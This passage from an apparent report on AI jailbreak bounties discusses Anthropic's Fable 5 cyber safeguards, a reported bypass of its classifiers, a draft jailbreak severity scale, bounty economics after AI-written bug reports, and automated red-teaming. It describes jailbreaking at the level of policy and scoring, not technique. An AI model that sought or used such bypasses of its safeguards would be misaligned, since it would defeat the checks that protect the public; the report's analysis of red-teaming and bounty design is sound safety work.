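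Anthropic's definition of "universal" also shifted during the month. At launch, a universal jailbreak was one that lets a user interact with a model as if its safeguards were not there. On 12 June, Anthropic described it as a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, and on 30 June, in a diagram caption, as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. A technique that unlocked every kind of malware but nothing in biology would probably count under the second and third definitions, but perhaps not under the first. The claim that no one had found a universal jailbreak is easier to defend under the first definition, which is the strictest.

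Anthropic considers Amazon's finding minor because of what it calls a safety margin. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It says Amazon's researchers got into this margin but not past it.

A margin like this produces bypasses that don't matter. Suppose two developers both block every request for a working attack, but one also blocks 1,000 kinds of harmless request. Getting an answer to one of those harmless requests would count as a bypass only for the more cautious developer. If regulators react to every reported bypass, that developer looks worse, although its model is no more dangerous.

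However, breaking into the margin can still be a warning, because a technique that works on harmless requests might work on harmful ones with a little more effort. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, which limits how much those particular results could help an attacker. The tests did not show what the technique would have produced from harder code, where Fable 5 should be better than its rivals. Testing this would have required trying the technique on vulnerabilities that no other model could find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but it did not describe any such experiment.

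### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute had become so damaging partly because companies and governments had no shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

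The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, with low, medium and high severity in between. Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can already do it | It speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
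| Breadth | How many distinct attacks the same technique helps with | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

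Anthropic separates capability gain, which concerns knowledge of cyberattacks, from ease of weaponisation, which concerns knowledge of how to handle language models. A jailbreak could help an expert hacker a great deal and still be so awkward that few hackers could use it.

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which judgement can raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three main reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produced a single result that is dangerous in itself, the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with other known ones. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or widely known the technique is.

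### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a critical flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of programs. It became public in December 2021, and companies spent weeks tracking down affected systems. Anthropic used it to show how the scale applies to the same behaviour at different times.

In the first version of the example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can. The capability gain is large because the attacker learns of a way into systems worldwide that nobody else knows about. If the technique works only on this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, so the total could understate the severity. An assessor can then raise the level, because Anthropic's reasons for doing so include a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

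In the other version, someone uses the same method to get a present-day model to find Log4Shell. Every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both versions, and the difference is in the other tools available.

Amazon's finding would probably score much like the second version. If weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, the capability gain is zero or close to it. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, because the administration thought Mythos-class models were in a category of their own. But it would have narrowed the argument to what the technique gets from Fable 5 that other models cannot provide, which people can test.

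Severity is measured against other tools, so if a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the score of every similar jailbreak of Fable 5 would drop towards CJS-0. That makes sense for deciding what Anthropic should fix first, since an attacker would use the rival's model anyway. But a regulator who looked only at the scores would see an improvement, even though the world had become more dangerous.

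### Paying by severity

A bounty based on the scale could reward narrow findings, which a prize for universal jailbreaks largely ignores. The levels are meant to grow by multiples, so the rewards could too. If CJS-1 earned $1,000 and each level paid five times as much as the one below, CJS-3 would earn $25,000 and CJS-4 $125,000. Anthropic's top reward for a universal biological jailbreak, $35,000, would fall between the last two. Testers would have a reason to report modest findings, and the developer could publish the number of valid claims at each level. Outsiders would learn much more from those counts than from the absence of a universal jailbreak.

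The scale would need changes first, because Anthropic designed it to decide how urgently to respond. The clearest problem is discoverability, where a technique gets the full score if it is public and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Bounties based directly on these scores would pay most for the easiest discoveries, and would pay testers more if they published before reporting. A bounty should leave out discoverability, or reverse it so that hard discoveries earn more.

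The company should also measure a jailbreak's capability gain against the tools available on the day of the report. Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak in July that lets the model find flaws no other tool can find, and the company scores it in October, after two rivals have released stronger models. The gain could have fallen to zero by then, so the company could pay less by delaying.

The floor gives testers some protection that qmail's reporters lacked, since a company cannot score a finding as high and then decide that it doesn't matter. But the floor applies only after somebody has assigned the four scores, which also takes judgement. A company that wanted to avoid paying could set the capability gain to zero, which ends the process at once.

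The choice of assessor therefore matters. The developer has the usage records and knows its classifiers best, but it would be rating its own failures. Amazon and Microsoft invest in or compete with some of the companies whose models' jailbreaks they would rate. Government agencies can test many models and have no reward to pay, though the June order shows that officials can act before anyone has published an assessment. Testers know their technique best but earn more from a higher score.

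An institute such as CAISI or its British counterpart could measure capability gain, the score that can end the process, by trying the same task on other models. It wouldn't need to see the developer's records, and it could publish the result without the technique. The developer could score the other axes and explain its reasons to the tester. Bramah's firm and Hobbs made a similar arrangement in 1851, using three arbitrators in a dispute over 200 guineas.

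### The reporting programme and later releases

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of the model for review. It promised that a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and said it would begin countermeasures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks.

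Anthropic named no reward for the programme in either of its posts. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also describes it without mentioning payment, so it may be a reporting channel rather than a bounty. Amazon's finding would have earned nothing under the March terms of Anthropic's standing bounty, which covered only biological threats. Published reward amounts would make the new programme much more attractive to the professionals who responded to Google's higher rewards in 2024. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, what levels it gave them or whether it has paid anyone.

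Anthropic lists bug bounties among the high-risk activities that it expected Fable 5 to block until the company had better ways to identify legitimate users. It has since offered bounty hunters a way round this through its Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts the safeguards on several newer models for approved users, in three tiers. Individual bounty hunters and maintainers of open-source software can apply for the first tier, Defense Access, and organisations can apply for any tier. This answers some of Moussouris's complaint, although defenders who are too small or too busy to apply still get the stricter safeguards.

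Anthropic called the CJS scale an early draft and asked for criticism. It does not appear to have published a revised version by early October, but its language had begun to change. In September it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5's successor. Anthropic had kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, but its classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

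If "critical" means CJS-4, the claim covers a single breakthrough on a very dangerous task as well as a universal jailbreak, provided an assessor rates it high enough. That makes it broader than Anthropic's June claim. It is still compatible with jailbreaks at the lower levels, including high-severity ones, which are only one step less serious on Anthropic's scale.

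## AI-written reports and the rising price of flaws, 2026

The dispute over Fable 5 was about how well an AI model could find software flaws. Bug hunters were already using such models every day, and during 2026 the companies and volunteers who received their reports changed their bounty programs.

### Finding flaws and checking reports

A bounty program mainly requires money to reward testers and staff time to check every report, including the wrong ones. Finding flaws used to be the harder part. AI models have made it much easier and can write a convincing report in seconds, but somebody still has to read it and decide whether the flaw is real. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a set of slides from October, he estimated that checking each report takes hours to days. He also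 said that better reports take longer to check.

Suppose a company receives ten valid reports a month and pays $2,000 for each. Checking any report takes four hours at $100 an hour. The number of valid reports stays the same while false ones multiply:

| | At first | Five times as many false reports | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| False reports | 40 | 200 | 400 |
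| Cost of checking | $20,000 | $84,000 | $164,000 |
| Rewards | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost per valid report | $4,000 | $10,400 | $18,400 |

The cost per valid report is the reward plus the checking cost, which is the cost of one check divided by the share of reports that are valid. In the last column, halving the reward saves only $1,000 per valid report, unless it also discourages people from sending false ones. Requiring a working demonstration saves far more. If staff can run the demonstration and dismiss a false report in 15 minutes, the cost per valid report falls to $3,400, less than at the start. Staff still have to run it, because the evidence in a report can be made up. One of Stenberg's slides described a report that included a record of a crash that never happened, in a function that did not exist.

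### curl stops paying

Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of 16 January 2026 described seven reports that arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but after a good deal of work the team concluded that none was a vulnerability. The curl project ended its bounty at the end of January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quoted the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

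The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which Stenberg called a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and it returned to HackerOne in March. By then the made-up reports had largely stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) said that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the team was confirming 15 to 16 per cent of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day and that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

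Stenberg attributed the better reports to improved tools and said on LinkedIn that many other projects had seen the same change, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Ending the bounty may also have put off some people who had been sending rubbish. It did not put off capable reporters, since curl received more good reports without a bounty than it had with one.

Good reports also take time to handle. From 1 July to 3 August curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts, according to Root.cz's *Projekt curl nebude v létě přijímat hlášení o chybách, vývojáři chtějí klid*. Root.cz blamed poor reports, which does not match Stenberg's own account. In October about ten new reports a day arrived for several days, which would keep five people busy full time at four hours per report. In a letter of 24 October 2026, Stenberg announced that curl would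 handle flaws of low and medium severity in public and keep only the more serious ones private. Some people advised him to ignore anything written with AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, answered that the reports were typically accurate, if too wordy, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would betray curl's users.

Some of the new reports come from AI companies. curl had joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, and on 5 November it received a single email listing 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which the scanner had rated low and one medium (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Stenberg reported that the team considered 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs and one completely wrong, which left five, or 11 per cent. He concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often classed bugs as vulnerabilities. The model was good at finding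 mistakes but worse at judging whether an attacker could use them, and people still have to make that judgement.

### GitHub and Google

GitHub had a growing queue too, but it kept its bounty. It began requiring a working demonstration of real security impact and replaced cash with branded goods for low-risk findings. It welcomed AI tools as long as testers checked the output themselves. Under a similar rule in its HackerOne programme, Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical.

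Then GitHub (2026) split the programme in two. For reports made from 27 July, it pays these amounts:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Testers qualify for the private programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Testers without a good enough record on HackerOne can send at most four reports to the public programme until they establish one. GitHub said it wanted to reduce noise and reward the quality of reports rather than the number.

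The limit on submissions is probably more useful against false reports than the lower rewards, because someone who can produce a report for almost nothing will still send one for a small chance of $250. The split also gives some testers a reason to wait. Someone who has found two high-severity flaws and a critical one could report the high-severity ones first, qualify for the private programme and then collect $30,000 for the critical one instead of $10,000. But there is a growing risk that another tester will report the critical flaw first.

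Google's *Expanding Transparency* said that its main bounty was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report was three times as long. Google did not say how much the total number of reports had grown, so the figure does not show how much more likely several researchers are to find the same flaw. In response, Google will automatically disclose reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more. It will do so at least 30 days after the fix, so that researchers and their AI agents can learn from them.

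### OpenAI pays more

On 2 November OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI had already raised the latter limit from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

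OpenAI's bonuses are new, and they are multiplied together. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains how an exceptional finding could earn $171,925. The $100,000 base grows by 30 per cent for a flaw in a recent feature and by 15 per cent for a high-quality report, reaching $149,500. The top level of a five-level loyalty scheme must then add another 15 per cent. OpenAI's other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Its reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The new amount matches a $30,000 base with the same three bonuses. Both examples are illustrations, not payments OpenAI has made.

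OpenAI said it wanted to encourage independent researchers, and that a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate and fix a flaw. Clubic noted that OpenAI did not present the increase in rewards as a response to AI-written reports. Part of the increase may be catching up, since Punto Informatico described the old rewards as low compared with competitors'.

curl and OpenAI moved in opposite directions for understandable reasons. A small open-source team short of time to check reports gains nothing by attracting more of them, especially when good ones arrive free. OpenAI has staff, money and its own models to help reproduce flaws, and it wants the difficult flaws that a tester with an ordinary AI tool would miss. GitHub did some of both. The price of an easy flaw has fallen, to zero at curl, while some companies pay more for hard ones and for people with a good record. Google's pay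 rise in 2024 supports that approach, because long-standing participants contributed most of the extra high-value bugs.

### Shorter disclosure deadlines

People who find flaws in other companies' software often set a deadline, after which they publish the details. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for such flaws, used to allow 90 days for a fix and up to 30 more for users to install it. In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

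Three days after Project Zero, Anthropic announced a change to its own disclosure deadlines for flaws that its models find in other people's software. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. Developers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic says that a person generally reviews each finding, and that it will try to agree a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the policy does not cover unreviewed findings, such as those from the scanner that curl used.

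Both organisations argue that flaws no longer stay secret for long. Anthropic wrote that the old policies assumed fixes moved at human speed and two people were unlikely to find the same bug, and that "neither assumption holds today". Project Zero added that attackers can now turn a published fix into an attack almost at once. It also said it was finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*.

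Neither has published a rediscovery rate that outsiders can check, but developers' accounts are consistent with the claim. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, has seen the same flaw reported on several consecutive days, according to Elektroniktidningen. He called secrecy pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find. Stenberg thought somebody else would have reported the 45 findings if Anthropic had not. Rediscovery also happened before AI tools were common. The Pixel lock-screen bypass of 2022, for example, had two finders.

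Suppose there was once a 10 per cent chance that somebody else would find a given flaw before a 90-day disclosure deadline. If such finds become ten times as frequent, the chance rises to 65 per cent. Shortening the deadline to 30 days reduces it to 30 per cent, which is still three times the original risk. This helps only if developers fix flaws faster, because otherwise attackers learn of unfixed flaws when the deadline passes. Vendors warned Project Zero of this, and said they might have to fix its bugs ahead of more severe ones. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, predicted that maintainers would burn out and give up, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

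### What changes for bypass bounties

If many testers run similar tools, an unclaimed reward becomes better evidence that a system lacks the flaws those tools can find. Testers also have less reason to delay reporting a flaw that someone else may soon report, so the delays that worried Ozment should shrink. The unclaimed reward is no better as evidence about flaws the tools miss, since 500 people running the same model may amount to little more than one search.

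Now that AI makes flaws easier to find, bypasses of mitigations are also more valuable relative to single flaws. Fixing one flaw gains little if a model can find another that afternoon, but a mitigation that makes a whole class of flaws useless to attackers keeps its value. Google has kept its large reward for defeating MiraclePtr while preparing to pay less for some individual Chrome bugs. People testing a mitigation should also find it easier to get the ordinary flaws they need to start with.

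Hours of human testing are becoming a weaker measure of what attackers could do. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours on a safeguard without a valid claim, which implies a rate of at most about one find per 1,000 hours. An attacker then runs 100 AI agents for a week, or 16,800 hours. If an agent finds flaws at a tenth of a tester's rate, the attacker could have up to an 81 per cent chance of success. At a fiftieth of the rate, the limit is 29 per cent. A developer would have to measure this ratio, and it would change with each new model. Testers' hours are also ambiguous, because a person supervising twenty agents for an hour has done much more than one hour of testing.

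Developers could report the number of attempts, the computing power used and the models testers worked with. Schechter's cost to break, measured in money, is also more useful than hours when testers work with AI, but it needs a date. Faster methods made the estimate for RSA-129 obsolete over 17 years, and a better AI model could do the same to a safeguard's test results within months.

The argument about rediscovery probably applies less to jailbreaks. The new tools find software flaws largely by reading code, which outsiders cannot do with a safety classifier on a developer's servers. But if automated tools start finding the same jailbreaks repeatedly, a confidentiality agreement will protect the public for less time, and the case for silencing testers indefinitely will weaken.

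The private biology programmes vet their participants, so they avoid most of the flood of AI-written reports that curl received. A public jailbreak programme would suffer more from such reports than a software bounty, because checking each one may require an expert. By the formula above, if each check costs $1,000 and one report in 50 is valid, checking adds $50,000 to the cost of each reward.

Developers can also run automated testers themselves. Anthropic said in October that it had built an automated system to attack its own defences, ahead of a January 2027 target. OpenAI has hired the security firm Cathedral Systems, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to probe its systems. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* quoted OpenAI's view that older methods are not enough. Bounties alone are not enough either, since experts with automated tools had already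 defeated an Anthropic safeguard that bounty testers had not fully beaten.

An automated test has a known cost, and a developer can repeat it on every release, adding to the same record each time. A bounty can then pay people to find flaws the automated search missed, as participants did in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. But outsiders have to trust the developer's account of an internal test, and a developer may give up sooner than an attacker would.
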